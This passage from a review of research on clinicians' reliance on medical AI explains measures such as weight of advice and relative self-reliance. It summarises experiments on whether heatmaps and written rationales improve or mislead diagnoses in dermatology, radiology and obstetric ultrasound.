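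*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger link. People's own ratings of their reliance on an AI system explained 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice. Most of the variation was still unexplained, so researchers who want to know what staff do with a system's output have to record their decisions. A trust questionnaire is suitable when the attitude itself is the outcome, for example when a hospital wants to know why staff object to a new system.

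### Weight of advice

For a numerical estimate, the usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the AI's estimate that the user moves:

Weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a clinician looks at an ultrasound image and estimates that a pregnancy is at 200 days. The model's estimate is 220, and the clinician's final answer is 213. The clinician moved 13 of the 20 days toward the model's estimate, so the weight of advice is 13/20, or 0.65. A weight of 0 means the clinician kept their original estimate, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the model's. A negative weight means they moved away from the model's estimate, and a weight above 1 means they moved past it.

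The formula gives misleading values when the first estimate is already close to the advice. If the clinician starts at 219 days and finishes at 222, the weight is 3, although the answer barely changed. Researchers either leave out cases where the first estimate nearly matches the advice or, as Küper and colleagues did, cap the weight at −1 and 1. The average can also hide differences between clinicians. An average of 0.65 could mean that everyone moved about two-thirds of the way to the advice, or that 65% of clinicians copied the model and 35% ignored it.

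The weight also doesn't show whether the clinician was right to move towards the model's estimate. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) judge this in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* by comparing the model's error with the error of the clinician's unaided estimate. Reliance is appropriate when the clinician moves towards the model's estimate if it is closer to the truth, or doesn't move if it is no closer. Moving towards a worse estimate is over-reliance, and not moving towards a better one is under-reliance.

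| True age | Clinician's first error (estimate 200) | Model's error (estimate 220) | Clinician moves to 213 | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 days | 5 days | 15 days | Over-reliance | 8 days |
| 212 days | 12 days | 8 days | Appropriate reliance | 1 day |

The clinician behaved the same way in both rows and could not have known which was true, so a single case is weak evidence of the clinician's judgement. Researchers need many cases to see whether clinicians change their answers more often when the model is better.

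This definition is based on the clinician's behaviour, not on whether the final estimate improved. If the true age is 205 days and the clinician changes their estimate from 200 to 207, the error falls from 5 days to 2. The definition still classes this as over-reliance, because the model's estimate was worse than the clinician's and any movement towards it counts. When the truth lies between the two estimates, a small move towards the worse one often reduces the error, so studies should report the final error alongside the reliance figures.

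### Why the unaided answer matters

For yes-or-no decisions, the simplest measure of over-reliance is how often the clinician's final answer is wrong when the AI's advice is wrong. This overstates over-reliance, because some clinicians would have made the same mistake without the AI. The results from Küper and colleagues show by how much. The table sorts all 5,352 decisions by whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were right. The labels come from two of the schemes that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) compares.

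| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Decisions | Traditional label | Label of Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 | Over-reliance | None |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 | Appropriate | None |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
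| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 | Under-reliance | None |
| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 | Appropriate | None |

The AI gave wrong advice in 1,115 cases, and the dermatologist's final answer was wrong in 625 of them (56%). But in 543 of those 625 cases, the dermatologist had already been wrong before seeing the advice. In the other 569 cases with wrong advice, the dermatologist's first answer was right, and they switched to a wrong one in 82 (14%). Recording only final answers would therefore have put over-reliance at 56% instead of 14%.

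The other 543 cases may still involve harm. Advice that repeats a doctor's mistake could make the doctor more certain of it and less likely to ask a colleague, and neither percentage measures these effects.

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that use only the cases where the advice and the first answer differ in correctness. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the formulas, which in words are:

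Relative AI reliance = changes from a wrong answer to the right one / cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

Relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

For the dermatologists, relative AI reliance was 10% (139/1,384) and relative self-reliance was 86% (487/569). Under-reliance was a bigger problem than over-reliance, because they usually kept their own answer, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy rose only from 63.9% to 64.9%.

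Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse, so researchers need to report both. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Reporting only the first result would have made the examples look like a clear improvement.

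A single score for appropriate reliance can mislead. If the AI is right in 80% of cases, a person who follows it blindly scores 80% under the traditional scheme. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that was not significant. The paper rightly warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

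Raees and Papangelis examined 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Ten used the traditional scheme, ten used the measures by Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues. In this last scheme, changing from a wrong answer to correct advice is called "beneficial over-reliance", although it counts as a success in the other two schemes. Anyone comparing rates of over-reliance between studies has to check which decisions each study counted as over-reliance.

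One drawback of asking clinicians for a first answer is that they may be reluctant to abandon it. In a real unit, an alert may also arrive before the nurse has any opinion about the patient. An alternative is to assign some clinicians at random to work without the AI and compare error rates. The dermatologists' first answers suggest roughly what this comparison would show. When the advice was wrong, 49% of their answers were wrong before they saw it and 56% afterwards, so wrong advice added about 7 percentage points of error. With a control group, nobody would have to answer twice, but the comparison could not show which clinicians the AI had misled.

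### Whether confidence matches accuracy

Higher confidence is an improvement only if the clinician is right more often. Confidence is well calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. One common measure sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

Calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g, and N is the total. Suppose doctors give 100 diagnoses with an AI's prediction. They are 90% confident in 60 of them, of which 48 are right, and 60% confident in the other 40, of which 24 are right. The gaps are 10 points and zero, so the calibration error is 0.06. With an explanation added, they are 90% confident in 90 diagnoses, of which 66 are right, and 60% confident in 10, of which 6 are right. The doctors still get 72 right, but the calibration error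 rises to 0.15. A study that only averaged the confidence ratings would show that the explanation made doctors more confident, which could be mistaken for a benefit.

The formula does not apply to a rating from 1 to 5, because the rating is not a percentage. Researchers can still check whether answers rated 5 are more accurate than answers rated 2. Küper and colleagues avoided a separate question about confidence by treating slider positions near either end as high confidence. This saves time, but a doctor may choose a middle position because the lesion looks borderline rather than because they lack confidence.

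### Ten clinicians estimate gestational age

Nicolson and colleagues measured trust, reliance, confidence and accuracy in one experiment. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician in the UK estimated gestational age, the age of a pregnancy, from 65 ultrasound images of the fetal head in three stages at least 24 hours apart. In the first stage they saw only the image. In the second they also saw the model's estimate, given as a range of about two weeks. In the third they also saw an explanation that matched parts of the image with parts of earlier images of known gestational age. Boxes and heatmaps marked the matching parts.

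| Average | Image only | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |

The prediction reduced the error significantly, but adding the explanation reduced it by only a further 1.4 days, which was not significant. Confidence was the only measure in the table that changed significantly when the researchers added explanations. Agreement with the statement "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1, which was not quite significant. The researchers had expected explanations to raise trust, which would increase reliance and so improve accuracy, but the results did not support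 any of these steps.

The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying it. In the third stage, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. Making these clinicians more sceptical of the AI would probably have increased their errors.

The averages hide large differences between clinicians. With explanations, six clinicians became more accurate and four less accurate, with changes in error ranging from a 7.1-day decrease to a 4.6-day increase. The agreement with the model of the clinician who improved most rose from 49% to 98%. Another clinician's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This clinician said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

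Clinicians who rated the explanations as helpful tended to improve (the correlation between their rating and the change in error was −0.74). They may have followed the model more closely, which would have reduced their error because the model was usually more accurate than they were. Nothing known before the third stage, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit, but with ten participants the study could have detected only a very strong predictor.

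The small sample also makes the main result uncertain. The paper lists the change in error for each of the ten clinicians, and these figures give a 95% confidence interval for the average change from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a deterioration of 1.7 days. The explanations may therefore have had no effect on average, or a useful one that the study was too small to detect.

Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice could account for some of the improvement and the rise in confidence. The order also affects the weight of advice. A clinician who estimates an age again a day later may give a different number even without advice, and if the first estimate was far off, the second is likely to be closer to both the truth and an accurate model's estimate. Some of the apparent reliance could be this drift, which could be measured by having a group repeat the task without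 AI. Giving half the clinicians explanations in the second stage would separate the effect of explanations from that of practice.

The task was also unfamiliar, because sonographers normally calculate gestational age from measurements such as head circumference and are not trained to judge it by eye. None of the ten reported having used heatmaps to analyse images before. The model was far more accurate than they were, so they had good reason to defer to it, and they might rely on it less in work they do every day. With more practice, they might also find the explanations less confusing.

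The clinicians who found the explanations helpful gave fewer moderate confidence ratings and more high and low ones. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that these clinicians were using the explanations to calibrate their confidence. That is possible, but a wider spread of ratings is an improvement only if the estimates given with high confidence were more accurate than those given with low confidence.

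### What reliance measures miss

All of these measures assume that the clinician and the AI answer the same question. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is often untrue in clinical work. It objects to the habit of judging clinical AI by trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task (TRAP).

Clinicians can use part of a recommendation. A doctor might accept the drug an AI suggests but not the dose, or follow more or less of the advice depending on how urgent the case is. Unlike a yes-or-no measure, the weight of advice can register partial movement along a single scale. In the study by Küper and colleagues, a rating had to be above 60 to count as correct for a malignant lesion. A dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 after the AI's rating of 83 had gone almost halfway to that rating. Under relative AI reliance, this would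 still count as a failure to use correct advice.

An experiment may also give the AI an unrealistic role. Participants usually study a case and then consult the AI, but a deployed system might show its advice after the doctor has ordered the treatment, too late to be useful. Reliance measured in the experiment would then be weak evidence of how much doctors rely on the deployed system.

Another objection is that the AI's task may be a small part of the clinician's. An AI's incorrect diagnosis could mislead a doctor but still prompt a test or early follow-up that helps the patient. Clinicians in the Norwegian cerebral palsy project doubted one high-risk prediction but still monitored the child more closely. A reliance score based on the diagnosis alone would record that they rejected the advice.

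Finally, clinicians use explanations in ways the designers did not plan, such as to justify a decision to a colleague, and these uses need not change the decision.

Sivaraman and colleagues recommend that researchers decide which behaviour they want to measure and then make the experiment as realistic as possible. For example, radiologists could write their diagnosis in free text, as they would for a real patient, instead of accepting or rejecting the AI's answer. Sivaraman and colleagues also warn against applying results from an AI in one role, such as an assistant, to an AI in another, such as an alarm.

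This position paper draws on earlier studies and reports no experiment of its own, so it does not show how often reliance measures lead to the wrong conclusion about a system. Its broader idea of value also leaves more room for selective reporting, so researchers should pre-register both the wider outcomes and their harms. For example, an extra test that the AI prompted might catch a disease or only add cost and worry.

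Sivaraman and colleagues want to keep reliance measures. The measures work well when the clinician and the AI make the same judgement, someone can later establish the right answer, and that answer largely determines what happens to the patient. Estimating gestational age and classifying a skin lesion nearly meet these conditions. For opaque, error-prone systems used in critical tasks, the researchers consider it essential that users rely on them only as much as is warranted.

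The intensive care alert predicts deterioration, but the nurse decides whether to check the patient. A nurse who thinks the alert is probably false may still be right to check, because a missed deterioration is much worse than an unnecessary review. Counting that visit as over-reliance would be a mistake. The hospital can instead measure reliance as the change in how often and how soon staff review patients, separately for true and false alerts.

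## What experiments with clinicians have found

An explanation can help some users and mislead others, and whether it helps or harms can also depend on whether the AI is right. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested both possibilities with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The detailed figures are from the earlier preprint, but Columbia DBMI's article on the published version, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, gives the same two main results in rounded form.

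### Four displays for lay people

The lay participants looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each mole was harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. One showed only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The other three each added either a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short written rationale.

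Half of the participants answered without the AI and then again with it. Their average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each display.

| Display | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written rationale | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

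Compared with the prediction alone, the rationale raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. Neither difference was significant on its own. The difference between the two effects was 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6), so the rationale seems to have made people's accuracy depend more on the AI's. The evidence is not strong, because this was one of three such comparisons and its p-value was 0.032. But the four displays are in the same order in both columns, as we would expect if each step down the table made people defer to the AI a little more.

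The rationale display had the best overall result only because the AI was usually right. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the gain would disappear once the AI's accuracy fell to about 61%. The AI also outperformed the participants, even when they had its help, so anything that made them copy it more often would have raised their average. The overall gain is therefore not evidence that the rationales helped anyone understand moles or the model.

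Nearly all of the benefit came from fewer false alarms on harmless moles. Across the four displays, AI assistance raised accuracy by 11.1 points on harmless moles and by 0.5 points on melanomas, and the gain on melanomas was not significant.

Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, poorly rated rationales still raised lay accuracy by about 9 points more than poorly rated similar images and 11 points more than poorly rated heatmaps. The rationales rarely included a feature that was absent, but often included one that was only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, and the rationale included the fact that its two halves did not match. A lay reader could check this against the photograph, find it roughly true and accept the wrong diagnosis.

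GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote the rationales for diagnoses made by the researchers' own image classifier. The researchers gave it each photograph and diagnosis and asked it to explain the reason, listing only features it was certain of. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier had reached its answer, so any match between the rationale and the classifier's computation was a coincidence. The study therefore shows the effect of having one model justify another model's diagnoses, but not the effect of written explanations that are faithful to the classifier's computation.

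The prompt also did not allow for evidence against the diagnosis, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have produced a confident tone. They ran the experiments in 2024. Newer models may describe photographs more accurately or produce more persuasive arguments, and these improvements could have opposite effects on someone who has received a wrong diagnosis. A new test should include a rationale that lists the features for and against the diagnosis.

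### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

The physicians had the harder task of typing as many as three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions, with no patient history. Without help, their first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases. The AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average, and the gain varied by display.

| Display | Gain in accuracy of first diagnosis | Gain in having the right diagnosis among the three |
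|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 25.8 points | 45.0 points |
| With heatmap | 21.6 points | 48.8 points |
| With similar images | 21.0 points | 43.8 points |
| With written rationale | 17.7 points | 36.9 points |

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article about the published study, that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. The preprint shows the same result for the first diagnosis, but clinicians did better with the heatmap when any of their three diagnoses could count. They did worst with the rationale on both measures. Their score on the first diagnosis was 8.1 points lower with the rationale than with the prediction alone, but the confidence interval ran from 20.7 points lower to 4.4 points higher. With four displays and two orders of presentation, each combination had only about 19 physicians, so the study could easily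 have missed a large difference in either direction.

Physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, whichever display they saw. This result is the basis for the study's best-known claim, that physicians, unlike lay people, resisted the AI's mistakes. But the physicians started at 11.5% accuracy, so they could not have lost more than 11.5 points even if they had all abandoned their own answers. The lay participants started at about 70%, so their accuracy could drop much more.

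There were also very few informative cases. About 76 physicians answered before seeing the AI's output, and each received about 2.5 wrong outputs, for a total of about 190 decisions. If they were right in 11.5% of these before seeing the output, wrong advice could have turned a right answer into a wrong one in only about 22 decisions, or five or six for each display.

Accuracy is also the wrong measure of how often physicians followed the AI's bad advice. When a physician changes from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis, their accuracy stays at zero. Researchers would instead have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answer.

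The physicians also rejected a lot of good advice. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but the physicians' first diagnosis with its help was right in only about 33%. They included the right diagnosis among their three answers in about 60% of cases, so they often seem to have listed the AI's suggestion second or third. This looks more like general caution than an ability to spot errors. The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues were similarly cautious.

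A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task gives better evidence that experience matters. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only on images where the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the proportion of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students. It was also 7.3 percentage points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less.

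However, this definition does not separate deference from lack of knowledge. A physician who ignores the AI and has an 11.5% chance of being right on each image would have about a 74% chance (0.885^2.5) of being wrong on every image the AI got wrong. The researchers would therefore usually have labelled this physician deferential. The same problem affects their finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI, because people who know less tend to fall into that group even if they ignore the AI.

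Rationales may have helped physicians judge how likely they were to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with rationales, a significant difference. Among lay people, the rationales weakened this relationship when the AI was wrong. If the result for physicians holds in a larger group, a rationale could help them decide when to ask a specialist, even if it doesn't improve the diagnosis.

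### Written and visual explanations

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) ran a better test of written explanations, with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The AI was right in 70% of cases.

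Each participant judged 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both, in random order. The researchers registered their plan in advance and offered double pay to the top 20% of participants. Each participant received six wrong suggestions in each condition, which gave about 510 decisions with wrong advice per condition, compared with fewer than 50 in the physician study by Xu and colleagues.

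Averaged over all cases, the four displays did not differ significantly. When the advice was wrong, accuracy with the written explanation was 6.2 points lower than with the heatmap and 7.3 points lower than with both together. Written explanations can therefore mislead people with medical training, at least those who are not specialists in the task. This result is more reliable than the apparent resistance of the primary care physicians, because it is based on many more errors and on a task in which participants' accuracy had more room to fall.

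The participants preferred the displays that misled them, ranking the written explanation highest on average and the heatmap lowest. They also estimated that the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although Kayser and colleagues had made all four equally accurate. A hospital that used a satisfaction survey to choose among these displays would probably pick the one that led to the most errors when the AI was wrong.

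Decisions also took longer with explanations, averaging 36.0 seconds without one, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. Seven extra seconds are trivial for one patient but add up to almost 12 minutes over 100 X-rays.

The researchers in this study generated the text with a model they had trained on radiologists' reports. The text described the location, size and certainty of findings, as a radiologist would, and was quite different from GPT-4V's bullet points about moles. The two studies still had similar results, so the problem is less likely to be specific to one language model. Neither shows that text is always worse than a picture, and Kayser and colleagues found some benefit when participants had both.

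Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of visual explanation in *Care to Explain?*, a study of 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. A local explanation marked the suspicious region on the patient's own image, while a global one compared the image with typical examples from other patients. When the AI was right, physicians were right in 92.8% of cases with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the AI was wrong, physicians were right in 23.6% of cases with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. The study had no group that saw the AI's advice without an explanation, so its results don't show whether either kind was better than none.

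These results also give some reason to doubt that medical training protects against wrong advice. Accuracy of about 25% is very low, though some of the cases may have been difficult even without AI. The local explanation had a clear advantage only when the advice was right, and it also made physicians faster, so it may simply have made the AI's advice easier to accept.

### Convincing reasons for a wrong answer

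An AI's advice can be right while its explanation is wrong, or the reverse. In Kayser and colleagues' study, three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. The researchers then split the explanations at the midpoint of these ratings, which gave four combinations: right or wrong advice, each with a higher-rated or lower-rated explanation.

| | Advice is wrong | Advice is right |
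|---|---|---|
| Explanation contains little correct information | It may reveal the error | It may cause doubt about a right answer |
| Explanation contains more correct information | It may make the error convincing | It supports the right answer |

When the AI's advice was wrong but its text explanation was mostly correct, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the advice than when they saw no explanation. In one of the paper's examples, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but the radiologists had rated its explanation highly. Improving the factual accuracy of explanations could therefore make some errors harder to catch.

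Heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when the quality of the explanation and the quality of the advice did not match. When they did match, text and heatmap together gave the best results, 7.1 points above text alone and 4.5 above the heatmap alone. The paper gives the combined display's advantage over no explanation as 4.3 points in one place and 6.3 in another, so the exact size is uncertain. A doctor can't choose to see only the matching cases, because identifying them requires knowing whether the AI is right.

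This supports Jin and colleagues' criterion of informative plausibility, that explanations should look reasonable only when the AI is right. Developers can check whether an AI meets this criterion before a trial by asking specialists to rate explanations for right and wrong outputs.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) tested whether explanations could reveal a serious fault in a model. Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Some of the AI predictions came from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, predict pneumonia because a patient was at least 80 years old. The researchers randomly chose half of the clinicians to also see heatmaps explaining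 the predictions.

| | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
| Standard model, with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps for the biased model highlighted parts of the image unrelated to the diagnosis, so they should have been a warning. They reduced the harm by only about 2 points, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points of extra harm to 7.2 points of benefit. A useful effect is still possible, but the heatmaps did not give most clinicians the protection people often expect from explanations.

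Jacobs and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in a decision that involves no images. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, 220 mental health clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, with or without an AI's recommendation, and the researchers compared their choices with those of an expert panel. The recommendations did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Wrong recommendations significantly reduced it when they came with a short, easy-to-understand explanation.

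A simple list of reasons caused harm in the 2021 experiment, as did fluent text from a language model in 2024. Ease of reading may be part of the cause, because a clinician can accept a short, plausible reason faster than they can look for evidence against it.

### Who answers first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested whether clinicians judge an AI's answer more independently after writing down their own diagnosis. Among 19 veterinary radiologists, those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first therefore helps only if over-reliance on the AI is a bigger problem than under-reliance.

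Xu and colleagues varied when lay people and physicians saw the AI's output. In the AI-first groups, participants answered with the output on the screen, then reconsidered after it disappeared. In the other groups, they answered alone and then saw the output. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy, changing lay accuracy by half a point and physicians' first-diagnosis accuracy by two points.

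In the preprint, the proportion of deferential physicians among those given a written rationale was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's suggestion first. Adjusting for other differences between the physicians reduced this gap to 12.1 points, which was not statistically significant (confidence interval −4.4 to 28.6). Among physicians who saw only the prediction, the order made practically no difference. The lay groups all had more deferential participants when the AI came first, by 7 to 10 points after adjustment, but none of these differences was significant. Columbia DBMI nevertheless reports that clinicians became noticeably more likely to defer when they saw the AI's suggestion first, especially with a written rationale.

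The problem with the definition of deference also applies here. Also, participants who answered before seeing the AI's output could still see it when they gave their final answer, but those who saw the output first could not. This may have encouraged those who answered first to follow the AI, hiding some of the benefit of answering independently.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, is a plausible reason for clinicians to commit to an answer before they look at the AI's. But the preprint is weak support for making this a rule, and in the veterinary study, clinicians who committed first were also less likely to accept good advice. Such a rule may not be possible for the intensive care alert, because the alert is often what first draws the nurse's attention to the patient.

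A hospital could use the two orders in different situations. A radiologist who is about to read a scan anyway can easily record an opinion first. For an alert, the hospital could withhold the reasons until the nurse has looked at the vital signs, which would separate the effect of the warning from that of the explanation. None of these experiments tested that design.

### Confidence improves more often than accuracy

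In experiments with dermatologists, explanations have often changed attitudes without changing decisions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda et al., 2024) describes a system that marks and names the features a dermatologist would look for. The study had three phases: no AI, the AI's diagnosis alone, and the diagnosis with an explanation. Among 116 dermatologists, adding the explanation significantly increased confidence and trust compared with the AI's diagnosis alone, but accuracy rose by less than one percentage point, which was not significant.

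A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), had a better result. Its 76 dermatologists achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on melanomas and the accuracy on harmless moles) of 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. The gain of 2.8 percentage points was statistically significant (p = 0.013). This is one of the clearest positive results for experts, and it uses the right baseline, which is the AI's prediction without explanations.

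The gain is still modest. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. If the explanation had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 20 would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The average gain is stronger evidence because it reflects how much each person changed. Before relying on the result, a hospital would want another group to repeat it with a different AI system.

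In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran et al., 2023), 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients each. For each patient, they saw either no suggestion, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI's suggestion, or an AI's suggestion with an explanation listing the factors that had influenced it most. The AI's suggestions changed the doctors' prescriptions considerably, but adding the explanation did not increase this influence.

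In the study by Nagendran and colleagues, the doctors' opinions of the explanations were also unrelated to how much the explanations had influenced their prescriptions. This differs from the small study of gestational age by Nicolson and colleagues, in which clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to become more accurate. The Nagendran study was much larger, but it measured influence rather than accuracy, so the two results could both be true. Researchers can't assume that ratings of helpfulness will predict changes in behaviour.

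Reviews of the field describe the same split between attitudes and decisions. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI Applications in Health Care* (Rosenbacke et al., 2024) found only ten suitable experiments among 778 articles. Explanations increased trust in five and had no effect or a mixed effect in the rest. Higher trust is harmful when the AI is wrong, so the five positive results are not evidence that explanations improved care.

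Gambetti and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 evaluations with clinicians in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods in Clinical Decision Support Systems*. More than 80% of the studies tested post hoc methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM. Explanations generally improved trust and diagnostic confidence, but they often increased mental effort and did not match the way clinicians reason. The studies typically included fewer than 25 clinicians each.

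Samples of that size are too small for the effects that larger studies have found. The gain in the 2025 melanoma study was 0.29 standard deviations of the change between the two conditions. An experiment of the same design with 25 dermatologists would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting it. To raise the chance to 80%, researchers need roughly

n = (2.8 / 0.29)² ≈ 93

dermatologists. The value 2.8 comes from the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success. Most small studies would therefore report no effect on accuracy even if every explanation they tested were as good as this one. Those that do report an effect will tend to exaggerate it, because only an unusually large difference reaches significance in a small group.

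Testing whether explanations help clinicians reject bad advice takes even more data. In the study by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists kept 86% of their right answers when the AI was wrong. If an explanation raised this to 91%, detecting the change would take about 630 such decisions in each group, even if every decision were independent. Only about 11% of the decisions in that study combined a right first answer with wrong advice, so with 24 images per person, each group would need about 250 dermatologists.

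Researchers can reduce this number by including more wrong advice, as Kayser and colleagues did, or by showing the same clinicians both versions on different cases. Adding errors makes the experiment less realistic, because clinicians who notice many mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be at work. But without the added errors, the experiment usually cannot answer the question.

### Should hospitals validate the model instead?

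Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reject the usual case for explaining individual predictions to clinicians. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, they argue that such explanations cannot give a doctor good grounds for accepting or rejecting a particular prediction.

A post hoc explanation approximates the model and has errors of its own. A hospital usually knows how often the model's predictions are right, but not how often the explanations are.

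Second, even an accurate heatmap shows only where the model found its evidence, not what that evidence was. People tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have used themselves, so an explanation can reassure a doctor without giving any evidence that the model is right.

Doctors prescribe some drugs although nobody fully understands how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective and reasonably safe. Ghassemi and colleagues argue that hospitals should judge AI in the same way, by testing it thoroughly on new patients, at other sites and in the groups where it is most likely to fail. They still see a role for explanations in helping developers and auditors find faults across many predictions.

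Later experiments support much of this. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians saw heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, but most of the harm from the biased model remained. Testing that model separately on older and younger patients would have exposed its bias before any clinician used it.

The dermatology study also shows how much the results depend on the model's accuracy. Xu and colleagues chose the images so that the AI would be right in about 79% of the physicians' cases, but in tests on the four main conditions, the same classifier had a balanced accuracy of only 47.8%. The large gains are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a clinic installed this classifier. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Groh and colleagues in which a tool with 84% accuracy narrowed the gap between physicians' results on light and dark skin, while one with 47%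 accuracy widened it. Ghassemi co-wrote both the 2021 argument and the dermatology study, so the two are not independent, but the results from Groh and Jabbour support the same conclusion.

Validation measures a model's average performance, but a doctor has to decide about one patient. If a model is right 90% of the time, the doctor still needs to know whether this patient is among the other 10%. A good explanation could in principle help. But it would have to look different when the model is wrong, and Jin and colleagues found no heatmap method that reliably did. In the study by Kayser and colleagues, text and heatmap together came closest, but their advantage depended on the explanation being good when the advice was right and poor when it was wrong. An estimate of the model's uncertainty for each patient might work better, and developers can check it against outcomes.

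The experiments may have tested poor explanations. Most used general-purpose heatmaps or simple lists, and the rationales in the mole study had no connection with the classifier. In the 2025 melanoma study, explanations in dermatologists' own terms did improve accuracy. This is a good reason to keep testing explanations, but it doesn't justify using an untested one, because its developer cannot know in advance whether it will resemble the successful system or the many others.

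Some people instead defend explanations by arguing that patients are entitled to reasons for decisions about their care, and that a doctor who can't give any has lost some responsibility for the decision. An experiment on diagnostic accuracy can't refute this, because the claim is about what doctors owe patients. But the reasons must be true, so a fluent rationale from a model with no information about the prediction would not meet this duty, even if patients found it satisfying.

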